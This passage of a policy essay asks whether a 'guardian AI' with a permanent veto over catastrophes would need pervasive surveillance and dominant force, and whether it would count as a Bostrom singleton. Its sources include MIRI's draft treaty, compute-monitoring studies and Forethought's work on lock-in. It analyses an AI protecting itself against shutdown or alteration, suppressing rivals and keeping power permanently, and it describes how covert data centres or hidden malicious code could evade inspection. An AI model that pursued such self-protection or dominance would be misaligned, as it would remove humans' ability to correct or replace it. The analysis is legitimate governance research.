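Nuclear weapons show how well this can work. Nielsen retells a conversation in which Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way of making a crude bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. We are protected because plutonium is hard to make and governments control it under the non-proliferation treaty. A watcher that can account for the plutonium doesn't need to monitor what everyone does at home.

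Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, doubt that preparations for a biological attack would be as easy to detect as those for a nuclear one. Hostile nuclear work is large enough to leave traces visible to satellites, whereas a few people in a small laboratory might prepare a biological attack. They think preventing such attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They cite the illegal drug trade, which has survived decades of police work and whose hidden channels a weapons laboratory could also use. The drug trade is better evidence about human police than about a superintelligence, but it shows how much activity people can hide when they have a reason to.

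Bostrom suggests some narrower controls on biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Governments could check the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories and require amateurs to have licences. He notes that existing rules differ between countries, which lets a bad actor look for the country with the laxest ones. A guardian AI with worldwide reach could prevent this. But Bostrom warns that these controls cover only some of the dangers and may not last.

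This method is hard to rely on permanently because it works only while the input stays scarce, and inventors keep making scarce things widely available. If someone designed a DNA synthesiser that anybody could build at home, the AI would have to watch homes or suppress the design. Suppressing it would extend the veto from attacks to a useful tool that almost everyone would use harmlessly.

An AI also has to know which inputs matter. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the technology tree in a video game, and marking the dangerous branches. He argues that Bostrom gives up too soon on steering technology itself. A superintelligence could probably draw a much better map than people could, and would then need to watch only a few dangerous branches. But the map would have to be almost complete, and anyone who stole it would have a catalogue of ways to destroy the world.

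### Inspection that reveals little

Broad monitoring can be designed to limit what officials see. Peterson and colleagues describe a decentralised network of automatic monitors that show data to people only if it meets criteria agreed in advance. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started an early experiment of this kind, called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals and decrypted it only if a judge found probable cause to connect the target with serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. So the safeguards were feasible, at least on that scale, but an institution that found them inconvenient could drop them.

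Bostrom calls his version "structured transparency". Several independent parties would each have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would receive only the information they legitimately needed. Nielsen goes further and asks for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He offers no design, but he is hopeful because he thinks the builders of past surveillance systems mostly served the regime and faced little outside oversight, so nobody has seriously explored the alternatives.

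Data centres suit this approach better than most places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews methods for checking compliance with international agreements on AI. One would let an operator prove cryptographically, without revealing private data, which training runs its chips had carried out. Others measure a building's power use and network traffic from outside the chips. Some of this technology is unfinished, but inspectors can fall back on switching the machines off, whereas biologists would not tolerate a similar shutdown of their work.

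A bolder design uses AI inspectors that are erased after each inspection. A laboratory's owner and the inspecting body examine a copy of an AI together, seal it inside the building, and let it look at everything. They erase it after it reports a single word, "clean" or "violation". This protects the laboratory's secrets, but it also prevents inspectors from combining what they found at different laboratories. If five laboratories each made one harmless component of something lethal, the inspectors would pass all five.

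Whether the AI is a singleton depends heavily on whose access to data these methods restrict. Encryption that hides data from human officials does not limit an AI that can read the data. If the guardian AI runs the whole network, citizens may have perfect privacy from one another while one agent knows everything about them. Forgetful inspectors would limit what the guardian AI knows, provided that people could verify the erasure. A network whose parts belonged to different owners would also limit it.

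### Defences that make attacks harmless

Another way to reduce the need for surveillance is to let some attacks happen but make them fail. Bostrom mentions air filtration, better public health systems and monitoring for disease outbreaks, none of which requires watching suspects. Suppose such defences made 99 out of 100 otherwise successful attacks harmless. With one attempt a year, the AI could then miss about 1 in 1,000 attempts, rather than about 1 in 100,000, and still provide 99 per cent safety over 1,000 years. That is still a strict limit, but an AI might meet it without making anyone wear a camera.

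MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects defence as a complete answer in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. Even where defenders would win eventually, attackers may have years in which to act first. The draft's example is AI systems that can break into critical computer networks before anyone has used similar systems to secure them. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but a defence that works half the time still doubles the miss rate that the world can tolerate.

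Some defences would be much like a powerful guardian themselves. Peterson and colleagues favour an "active shield", a network of devices that would detect attacks with advanced nanotechnology and respond at once. They think this is more achievable than preventing the attacks, and they want many parties to design the shield in the open and deploy it simultaneously. The shield would still have an effective monopoly of force, so it raises the same question of how much force the veto-holder must have over everyone else.

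### A veto over new superintelligence

Computing power looks like the ideal scarce input to monitor. An AI with the goal of preventing rivals, such as the Gatekeeper or the night watchman, could watch chips without watching people's homes. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in the most advanced AI chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track new chips from the factory to a monitored building, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

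MIRI's draft treaty shows what such a regime might require. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a computer performs, and sets three limits:

- It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations.
- It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.
- It bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

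These limits are strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the agreement with three other proposals, which would prohibit training only above 10^25 or 10^27 operations.

Old chips are harder to control than new ones because inspectors first have to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify most of the remaining owners but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites can spot a building with about 10,000 H100s because it needs an unusual amount of cooling equipment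 for its size. A building with 1,000 has cooling like that of a supermarket or a hotel, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The 10,000 figure rests on one analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to spot smaller sites, and a superintelligence surely could. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if the owners work to conceal them.

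If an AI with a permanent veto controls every new chip, it has to find the old ones only once, and these will eventually wear out. This advantage helps only if dangerous training continues to need so many chips, and it probably won't.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and that better methods cut that number threefold every year, the historical rate that MIRI's draft uses. After a little over four years, the same capability fits under the 10^24 cap. To keep excluding what the cap excludes now, the treaty's members would have to lower it about 59,000-fold in ten years, to less than 2 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 running at full speed, roughly 10^15 operations a second, would reach that limit in about five hours.

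The same trend shrinks what the AI has to find. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations. Once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold, the 100 chips in a container can meet it in the same time. Sixteen chips, which the draft lets anyone keep without inspection, could meet it in about two years.

Threefold a year may well be too slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold, but warns that the guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after MIRI's own draft treaty,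 finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and expects about 20-fold for the following year.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Source of the figure | Time until a 10^26 task fits under a 10^24 cap | Cut in the cap needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years | 1,000-fold |
| 3-fold | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 4.2 years | 59,000-fold |
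| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years | 60 million-fold |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2 years | 10 billion-fold |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.5 years | 10 trillion-fold |

The highest numbers in the last column are absurd. At 20-fold a year, a single H100 could train the dangerous system in a hundredth of a second after ten years, so progress must slow long before that. The time until the cap first fails is more informative, because it depends on only a few years of progress. On all these figures it is between one and a half and seven years, which is very short for a veto that should last forever. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) reports that existing estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

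Some evidence suggests that a low cap would itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. At the scale of 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, whereas an earlier study estimated a factor of 22,000 for the field as a whole. A cap that prevented large runs would therefore also prevent the larger savings. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments behind this finding stopped at 10^18 operations and left out improvements in data, which may account for most of the recent gains. Even by the paper's method, better algorithms save more than a factor of two each year at 10^23 operations, so a cap of 10^24 would not eliminate the savings.

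Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Together with a threefold gain from better methods, that would cut the cost of a fixed capability about 4.5-fold a year.

MIRI recognises in its draft that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if these trends continued. It doubts that anyone could monitor them all and thinks it would be wrong to try, so the draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which is far fewer than 8 billion, but monitoring what people think about is more intrusive than counting their chips. A sudden discovery could also defeat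 the plan. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress by itself.

A guardian AI could not copy this plan as it stands. MIRI wants to stop development before anyone trains an AI that can do AI research. Once one exists, governments would also have to control how people run existing systems, which would be more invasive, according to the draft. The guardian AI arrives after that point. If people in its world have capable AI assistants, potential researchers no longer number only in the thousands, and the guardian would have to watch what those assistants are working on.

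### Which vetoes need broad surveillance

A guardian AI that only refuses to help needs to see little more than the requests people make of it. One that withholds its consent needs to know what it is approving, and human inspectors need to watch the places where people could go ahead without approval. Interdiction can also require only narrow surveillance if the forbidden act is large and slow. The assembly's probes are an example, because accelerating even one kilogram to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes about as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases. Nobody could gather that much energy in secret from an AI that watched power stations and launch sites. Narrow surveillance would also be enough to detect preparations for an invasion and, as long as plutonium stays hard to make, the building of nuclear weapons.

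To permanently stop nearly every attack with engineered germs, an AI needs broad surveillance unless DNA synthesis remains easy to control or defences become very good. To veto new superintelligence, it can begin by monitoring a few chip factories and some very large data centres. But if training keeps getting cheaper, the AI will have to extend its monitoring to small businesses and then homes, or else restrict research and watch the researchers.

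A veto over every cause of extinction is the most demanding, because it includes methods that nobody has discovered yet. A designer could reduce the surveillance by forbidding fewer acts, but how much depends on which acts remain forbidden. The reader of Neyman's post wanted a Guardian AI to prevent only rival AIs and self-replicating weapons. That is one of the shortest lists, but those two dangers are the hardest to watch for.

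## What force the AI must hold over others

A guardian AI that relies on interdiction must be able to stop a launch as well as detect it. If the sixty members who voted for the probes go ahead anyway, and their countries' armies guard the launch sites, the AI has to get past those armies. It also has to survive the encounter, because someone may try again later. Critics argue that these requirements alone make it the strongest power in the world.

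### From a ban on catastrophe to a ban on rivals

Their argument has five premises:

1. A permanent veto has to work at every later date, so its holder must survive every attempt to switch it off, alter it or overpower it.
2. Some of the people it blocks will make such attempts. Over a long enough time, they will include the strongest states and the most capable AIs of their day.
3. If the holder waits until a challenger is strong enough to win, it has waited too long. It must stop others from becoming able to override it.
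4. Most of the things that could override it are not catastrophic in themselves. They include armies, factories and other superintelligences with harmless aims.
5. An agent that can always keep everyone else from acquiring such things dominates them all.

If these premises are true, the ban covers rival powers as well as catastrophes, and the AI dominates everyone within its reach, however rarely it acts.

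Suppose the sixty build a second superintelligence whose only task is to protect their launch sites from interference. The guardian AI would lose its veto over launches if it let them finish, so to keep the veto it must forbid a machine that would not kill anyone. It could argue that disabling the only safeguard against extinction makes extinction more likely, so an attack on the veto counts as a catastrophe under the veto's own terms. A permanent veto over catastrophe therefore implies a power to protect the veto itself, even if nobody writes that power down.

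The step from surviving challenges to preventing them resembles a well-known problem in the theory of war. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, summarises the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight. If two states agree on their chances of winning, they can avoid the losses of a war by dividing the disputed resources in proportion to those chances. But nothing forces the stronger side to keep the bargain. If it has a 60 per cent chance of winning and receives 60 per cent of the resources, it becomes stronger still and can demand more.

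If a coalition had a 20 per cent chance of defeating a guardian AI, both sides might prefer a compromise to a fight, perhaps permission for a few launches. But even one launch could be fatal, and each concession would strengthen the coalition for its next demand. The AI can safely refuse to bargain only if its rivals have almost no chance of winning.

### Self-protection clauses in the proposals

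Goertzel's AI Nanny is explicitly required to stop technologies that threaten its other goals. One critic raised Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this applies to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. It would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and its goals would include "the maintenance of this situation for 200 years". His answer to the worry about power-seeking therefore assumes that the Nanny would already have power and a duty to keep it.

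Another critic asked how the Nanny would recognise a new technology smarter than itself. Goertzel compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. He admits that installing the Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Once it had its robots and factories, it would hardly need any government's help to stay in charge.

Two of the night watchman's duties, preventing competing ASIs and protecting its own integrity, help it keep its lead over other systems. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman expects the AI to keep the peace fairly easily because no other system will come close to it in ability. The AI "will make sure that the world stays that way" until the major powers amend or retire it. Neyman makes this dominance part of the design, though critics present it as an unwelcome consequence of the veto.

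These two AIs would keep their lead in different ways. The night watchman improves itself, so it can let others build more capable systems over time. The Nanny is strongly inhibited from raising its own intelligence quickly, so it has to limit everyone else's technology. Goertzel accepts this restriction because it would end after 200 years. If such an AI held a permanent veto, the restriction would have to be permanent too.

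Even a huge initial lead is not enough to keep a veto permanently. Suppose a guardian AI has 100 times the resources of its strongest rival, but the ratio between them shrinks by 1 per cent a year because the rival grows faster. The rival catches up in about 460 years. It could catch up much sooner, since growth sometimes accelerates in one place first. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent, and from the margins of politics to a leading military position. To keep its veto, the AI must grow as fast as its fastest rival or prevent anyone from growing faster.

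Forethought's essay *A nightwatchman on every probe* is the most explicit about how much force the AI needs. It requires the AI aboard each probe to maintain a decisive strategic advantage over the whole colony. The AI might have to monitor the growth of industry and make sure that every new ASI either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it. It also stops any probe from leaving the colony without a copy of the AI on board. Forethought wants enforcement to be as narrow as possible and still concludes that the enforcer must dominate, which supports the critics' argument more strongly than the same conclusion from an opponent would.

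### How a dominant institution could last

*AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote for Forethought, considers whether such dominance could last once somebody had it. It makes three assumptions about what it calls a dominant institution:

- It has uncontested military and economic dominance.
- It can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its aims.
- It tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

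The AI agents need only be about as capable as people. Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to obey. A dominant institution could have its own AIs run the army, the power stations and the factories, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike. Opponents would have to attack it, and its AIs could outnumber them and watch for attacks. It could also keep copies of everything it needed in many places, so only a worldwide disaster could destroy it. Even an asteroid that filled the sky with dust for years would do little harm to machines running on nuclear power.

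The most extreme arrangement that Forethought considers for a living population is a separate AI watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together may match the computing power of a human brain. Watching everyone at that price would cost about $88,000 per person per year, which adds up to about six times the world's annual economic output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6- and 300-fold per decade. After a decade at the fastest rate, the total would be about 2 per cent of today's world output, but at the slowest rate it would still equal all of it.

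Forethought thinks that much less control would probably be enough. The institution might only need to prevent other people from doing three things:

- building weapons of mass destruction;
- building a rival institution of similar economic or military strength;
- leaving its domain to settle empty parts of space.

The AI might also have to suppress some technologies. For instance, if it relied on AIs with unusually stable goals, it might have to stop other people from building more capable ones. It would probably not need to censor political ideas, because its essential supporters would be machines that do not change sides. Forethought's main doubt is about hacking, since a single attack might do worldwide damage in a very centralised world but not in one with many independent powers.

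*AGI and Lock-in* doesn't prove the critics right, because it assumes dominance and argues that it could last. The critics need to show that a narrow but permanent veto requires dominance. Forethought says it assumes a "singleton-like entity" to show that stability is possible at least under that condition, and that stability might need much less. It adds that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

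The short list does help the critics in another way, because it is almost the same list that an institution would need if it cared only about its own power. Even a guardian AI that cared only about extinction would forbid weapons that could kill everyone, rival superintelligences that might do so, and uncontrolled probes. So a supporter can't show that a guardian AI falls short of dominance by pointing out how little it forbids. Opponents can't infer a wish to rule from the list either, because, as Forethought observes, any civilisation that wants to survive has to control weapons that could destroy it.

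### A lasting ban on leaving

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from a single prohibition, a ban on settling other star systems. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a world government that has limited population growth, economic competition and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could undo these limits by growing or competing unchecked. The government could try to rule them from Earth, but messages would take years to arrive, and its decisions would slow down if distant colonists took part. One colony that escaped control for long enough could multiply and cancel out the government's success everywhere else.

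Hanson therefore expects such a government to be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. He thinks any civilisation that had kept up such a ban for millions of years must have created a strong and persistent world government. A reader of the post replies that people escape every year even from North Korea, and asks what kind of tyranny could prevent every escape for ever.

In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson explains why a government might never relax the ban. If free expeditions leave, Earth may soon have to fight for control of itself against their "arbitrarily-strange and powerful descendants". Earth could instead let expeditions leave under permanent restrictions, but he calls that "crazy hard" and unlikely to happen. Forethought's nightwatchmen are an attempt to do this. The enforcer travels with the settlers, which reduces the problem of distance but requires a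 dominant AI in every colony.

Hanson's government bans colonies to protect its many aims, while a guardian AI would have only one aim. Both need the same force, because either must be able to stop a great power's launch, whether the reason is vacuum decay or economic competition. But stopping every launch is different from governing. Launching a fast probe takes so much energy that an AI might enforce the ban by destroying equipment at a few sites, without collecting taxes or running courts. Hanson's argument is good evidence that a lasting ban takes supreme force, but weaker evidence that it takes a government.

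### Why threats are not enough

A country can often deter an attack it could not defeat, by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. A guardian AI that could do the same would need far less force. Suppose someone would gain 100 from a successful attack and lose 50 from a failed one. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected result is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than one-third. An AI that could stop a little over two-thirds of attacks would therefore deter this attacker.

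In general, an attacker who would gain *G* or lose *L* attacks only if the chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 100, raising the loss from 50 to 300 raises this threshold from one-third to three-quarters, so the AI would need to stop only a little over one attack in four. If everyone reasoned like this, a fairly weak AI could protect the world by imposing severe penalties.

But some people do not care about the penalty. For them *L* is zero, and so is the threshold, so they attack whenever they have any chance of success. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people much like this. The AI can protect against them only by stopping their attacks, and a one-third chance of success is far too high if success means extinction. Three independent attempts at those odds would have about a 70 per cent chance of killing everyone.

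People with much to gain are also hard to deter. If the sixty believe that the freedom of a whole galaxy is at stake, they might value success at 10,000 rather than 100. With a loss of 50, they would go ahead if they had more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of success. Overconfidence has a similar effect, because a government with a 10 per cent chance of success may believe it has 40 per cent.

Punishment also requires someone able and willing to carry it out. Forethought points out that other galaxies might take millions of years to learn that an aggressor had conquered one of their neighbours, and might then choose not to intervene. If the aggressor had triggered vacuum decay, nobody would survive to respond. Forethought's nightwatchmen therefore have to prevent the worst acts on the spot.

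The night watchman's warning to Russia threatens only a mild penalty, the loss of some weapons, so Neyman relies for deterrence on the invasion having almost no chance of success. The warning therefore depends on the AI really being much stronger than the Russian army, and the AI has to prove that strength if the Russian government behaves irrationally.

### Defences, coalitions and a lead in one field

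A supporter of a narrow veto might reply that the AI only needs to be hard to destroy. If it kept thousands of hidden copies of itself, it could survive any attack and so let rivals grow, even if it couldn't conquer anyone. Assadi argues that strong defences can free a group from the need to compete with its neighbours, and suggests the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean as an example. Before ships could reach their islands, they could remain hunter-gatherers while farmers took over the good land on the continents.

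Interdiction requires the AI to act inside other people's territory. If strong defences are available to everyone, they also protect the people the AI needs to stop. It could not, for example, prevent the release of a plague from a laboratory it could not enter. Such defences would help the AI survive but leave it unable to do its job. If they also protected everyone from the plague, the world would have less need of the AI, but even the strongest defences could not keep out vacuum decay, as Forethought argues.

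A coalition of states might supply the force instead. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a similar arrangement, a guardian AI could give or withhold its consent, and governments would enforce its decisions.

Assadi gives examples of people who cooperated without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and watched one another for cheating. Countries also limited the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. In both cases, the group could survive some cheating and correct it afterwards, but a veto over extinction might fail completely the first time somebody cheated.

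Preventing even the first violation takes much stronger enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is trying to build a bomb, but it cannot use force. Assadi writes that global organisations would become a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly. So a coalition that could uphold the veto against any state would itself be dominant. The objection shows that the AI need not have the force itself, but somebody must, and for a permanent veto the coalition would have to stay together for ever.

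Governments that do not trust one another might try to build an enforcer together. Assadi describes Bostrom and Shulman's idea of "treaty bots", robots that autonomously enforce an agreement so that the parties cannot go back on it. But each party would have to check that the others had not hidden anything in the software. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write malicious code that looks harmless, and its 2015 task was software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. If one government hid something similar in a guardian AI, it might be able to use the shared enforcer as its own army.

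Alternatively, the AI might need to be superior in only one field. Neyman considers dividing the night watchman into several systems, one to protect the world from biological threats, another from unsafe AI, and so on. The biological system might need to know more biology than anyone else but have little other power. A government could then get rid of it by cutting off its electricity or bombing its computers, without having to beat it at biology. The system would therefore need a separate defender stronger than an army.

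A lead in one field can also be enough to rule the world. Assadi suggests that if only one nuclear power could block nuclear missiles, it might be able to use its own missiles to conquer everyone else. A guardian AI with a missile shield but no missiles could prevent a nuclear war without being able to start one. For this danger, then, a designer could give the AI much less than general dominance, provided that somebody else protected the shield, but the shield would not help against a virus.

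### Whether supremacy can last

*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) disputes Bostrom's statement that a singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eventually eliminate every possible agency, whatever that agency did. The most likely example is the end of the universe, perhaps through heat death, when no process that could support thought can continue. Others are the exhaustion of some essential resource and natural vacuum decay. If even one such threat exists, no agency has the power Bostrom describes, at least if we take him literally.

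Hanson's deadline is nearer. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he expects any power that dominates Earth's civilisation to face competition from aliens in about a billion years. Forethought also treats aliens as an exception to its argument, since they might already be stronger than the dominant institution when the two first meet. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. But a million years is about three times as long as our species has existed, so the assembly would have little reason to care whether the rule lasted that long or much longer.

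Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that the trouble will come from inside, and much sooner. Any agency large enough to rule the world needs specialised parts, such as intelligence services, armed forces and industries. Their practical interests conflict even if they agree on ultimate values. An outside enemy can force them to cooperate, but a world ruler has none, so the parts begin to compete and sometimes go to war. The essay also cites results by Gödel, Löb and others about what formal systems can prove about themselves, and takes them as a sign that no agent can guarantee its own unity.

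The mathematics gives this argument little support, because an agent that cannot prove it will hold together may still do so for a very long time. The political evidence is better, but it comes from institutions made up of people with ambitions of their own, which copies of one AI might not have. Whether an AI's goals would stay the same for that long is a separate question. Hanson gives some reason to doubt it, noting that software can be copied forever and yet "consistently rots".

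An AI that cannot stay supreme can be neither a permanent singleton nor the holder of a permanent veto by interdiction, so these doubts do not help supporters of a narrow veto. If a rival overpowers the AI, or its parts go to war with one another, the veto fails too. Both may be possible if "permanent" means a million years, but both are doubtful if it means literally for ever. A temporary failure is worse for the veto. A world government that loses control for ten years may regain it, but if a guardian AI loses control for one afternoon while the sixty launch their probes, it cannot call them back.

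## Checking the veto-holder against Bostrom's definition

A guardian AI that can hold every launch site against every army has one of the two powers in Bostrom's definition, because it can prevent threats to its own supremacy. To be a singleton, it must also be the only agency at the highest level and have the second power, the ability to control the major features of its domain. Finally, it must be able to solve global coordination problems, an ability that Bostrom describes as the one essential property all singletons share.

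Bostrom introduces the two powers with the phrase "among its powers would be", which reads more like a description than an exact test. Robert Nozick faced a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when he asked whether a private protection company could count as a state. He would let the precise wording of a definition decide such a question only if its author had devised it for equally complicated cases and it had passed tests on them. Bostrom's short note doesn't discuss an agency that is supreme on one question and stays out of all the others, so where the wording is unclear, we have to ask what the concept is for.

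### Who has the last word

In the world with the assembly, the assembly makes the final decisions on taxes, schools and roads, and the AI makes them on catastrophes. If each were supreme in its own field, there would be two agencies at the top and therefore no singleton.

But the assembly's field and the AI's overlap. Suppose the assembly votes to build an enormous particle accelerator. The majority considers this a decision about the science budget, but the AI thinks the accelerator carries a small risk of vacuum decay. Whoever settles this disagreement is the higher authority, because it determines how much the other may decide. The AI settles it, because a catastrophe veto covers whatever its holder judges to be catastrophic.

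Constitutional courts seem to be a counterexample, since they can strike down laws and decide which laws they may review, yet few people would call them the rulers of their countries. But a court needs officials to obey it, and legislators or voters can usually amend the constitution. An AI that withholds consent is in much the same position, while one that relies on interdiction enforces its own rulings.

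The human panel that Neyman suggests in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* could change whether the AI meets Bostrom's definition. If the AI always obeys the panel, the panel makes the final decision about what the veto covers, but the AI would still make that decision if the panel were simulated.

The supremacy condition is easier to apply. A permanent veto by interdiction meets it, but a veto by refusal or withheld consent doesn't, since neither gives the AI any force to stop a challenger.

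### Taxes, borders, space and technology

Control of major features is the hardest condition. Bostrom's examples, taxation and the allocation of territory, make more sense as illustrations of things on which much else in a society depends than as requirements. If a singleton had to control both, a guardian AI would fail because it levies no taxes. But a world dictatorship that funded itself by selling minerals would fail too, and it would clearly be a singleton.

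Borders are one such thing. A ban on invasion does not draw borders, and states could still exchange land or merge. Neyman says the night watchman would let countries form a world government, provided nobody coerced them. But the ban does affect who gets what. As a reader of the post points out, war is the last resort behind today's negotiations, so their outcomes depend heavily on what replaces it.

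Suppose a state holds a province worth 100 to each side. Its stronger neighbour would have a 70 per cent chance of taking the province in a war, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 70 − 20 = 50 to the neighbour, so it can refuse any settlement worth less than that. Once the AI forbids invasion, the state that holds the province needn't give up anything. The ban weakens the neighbour's bargaining position by at least 50, even though the AI has expressed no opinion about the province.

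A pure catastrophe veto is narrower, since it covers a war only if the war might end in extinction. Even then, the AI has to choose a method. Stopping the war protects the existing border. If the AI disables only the nuclear missiles and lets the armies fight, a small country that relied on its missiles may lose territory to a larger neighbour.

Space matters much more, because the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. The same reader notes that present property rights could serve as the fallback on Earth, but most of space has no owners. Any starting rule would favour somebody, and a major power might reject a night watchman whose rule left it worse off than it expected to be without one. Neyman has not worked out how the AI should open space to claims over time. Until the AI opens space, it is deciding that nobody gets any of it.

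A supporter could reply that postponing claims is different from allocating territory. The Antarctic Treaty has frozen claims to Antarctica since 1961 without making anyone the continent's ruler. But the states that agreed to that freeze can agree to end it, whereas the assembly cannot end the AI's freeze. A permanent freeze also has the same effect as deciding to leave space empty.

The AI can shape the settlement of space even if it proposes no plans and blocks only some. If the assembly considers five plans and the AI rejects four as catastrophic, the assembly can choose only between the fifth and staying at home.

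An AI that bans further superintelligence controls a third major feature, how far technology can advance. The night watchman would let other AIs become more capable as it improved itself, but would decide how fast.

This could matter more than any tax. If an economy would grow by 10 per cent a year without the ceiling but grows by 3 per cent with it, then after 50 years it is about 4.4 times its original size instead of about 117 times. The ceiling has reduced that year's output by about 96 per cent, as much as a 96 per cent tax would reduce people's incomes. The growth rates are invented, and the ceiling was well worth having if an unrestricted superintelligence would have killed everyone. But the example shows that an agency can greatly affect people's wealth without collecting any money.

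A guardian AI may therefore control territory beyond the Earth and how far technology can advance, while leaving wages, schools, religion and family law alone. Bostrom doesn't say how many major features an agency must control to count as a singleton. Territory and technology would be hard to leave out of any list of major features, because they affect how large and wealthy a civilisation can become.

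### Which coordination problems it can solve

A guardian AI would solve only some of Bostrom's coordination problems. It could stop the use of weapons that threaten extinction, but states might continue to waste money on an arms race with lesser weapons. It could stop a race into space if it judged the loss of shared resources to be comparable to extinction. If a small group used new technology to take most of the world's wealth without killing anyone, the veto might not apply.

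Slow evolutionary pressure towards a dreadful way of life is even harder for a veto-holder to prevent, because there may be no single act to block. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could deliberately change which kinds of individuals or behaviour succeed. That would mean shaping society rather than blocking an act, and a guardian AI would leave such tasks to people.

An AI able to disarm any state could do much more than veto catastrophes. It could make governments keep an agreement on military spending or carbon emissions, if it chose to. Bostrom's condition concerns the *ability* to solve such problems, so whether the AI meets it depends on whether an ability the AI will never use should count.

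### An enforcer that people hardly notice

One passage in Bostrom's note bears directly on narrow vetoes. He writes that a superintelligent singleton might be "virtually undetectable" in its inhabitants' everyday dealings, and could merely enforce certain background conditions, for instance to guarantee security or carry out a few other minimal tasks of government. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as a tendency to micromanage and to expand its own powers, though some would.

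So a supporter can't prove that a guardian AI isn't a singleton by pointing out how little it does. But the passage doesn't prove that every guardian AI is one, because Bostrom begins with a machine that is already a singleton and describes how it might behave. An AI that enforces one background condition might be a singleton holding back most of its power, or it might have very little power. The AI that withholds its signature and depends on human inspectors is the weaker kind.

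### Ability and control in fact

Bostrom's wording favours counting unused power, because he refers to abilities throughout his definition. His example of a friendly superintelligent machine also fits this reading. He requires that nobody be able to thwart the machine's plans, but he does not say how many plans it must have. A guardian AI whose only plan is to prevent catastrophe could therefore meet that description.

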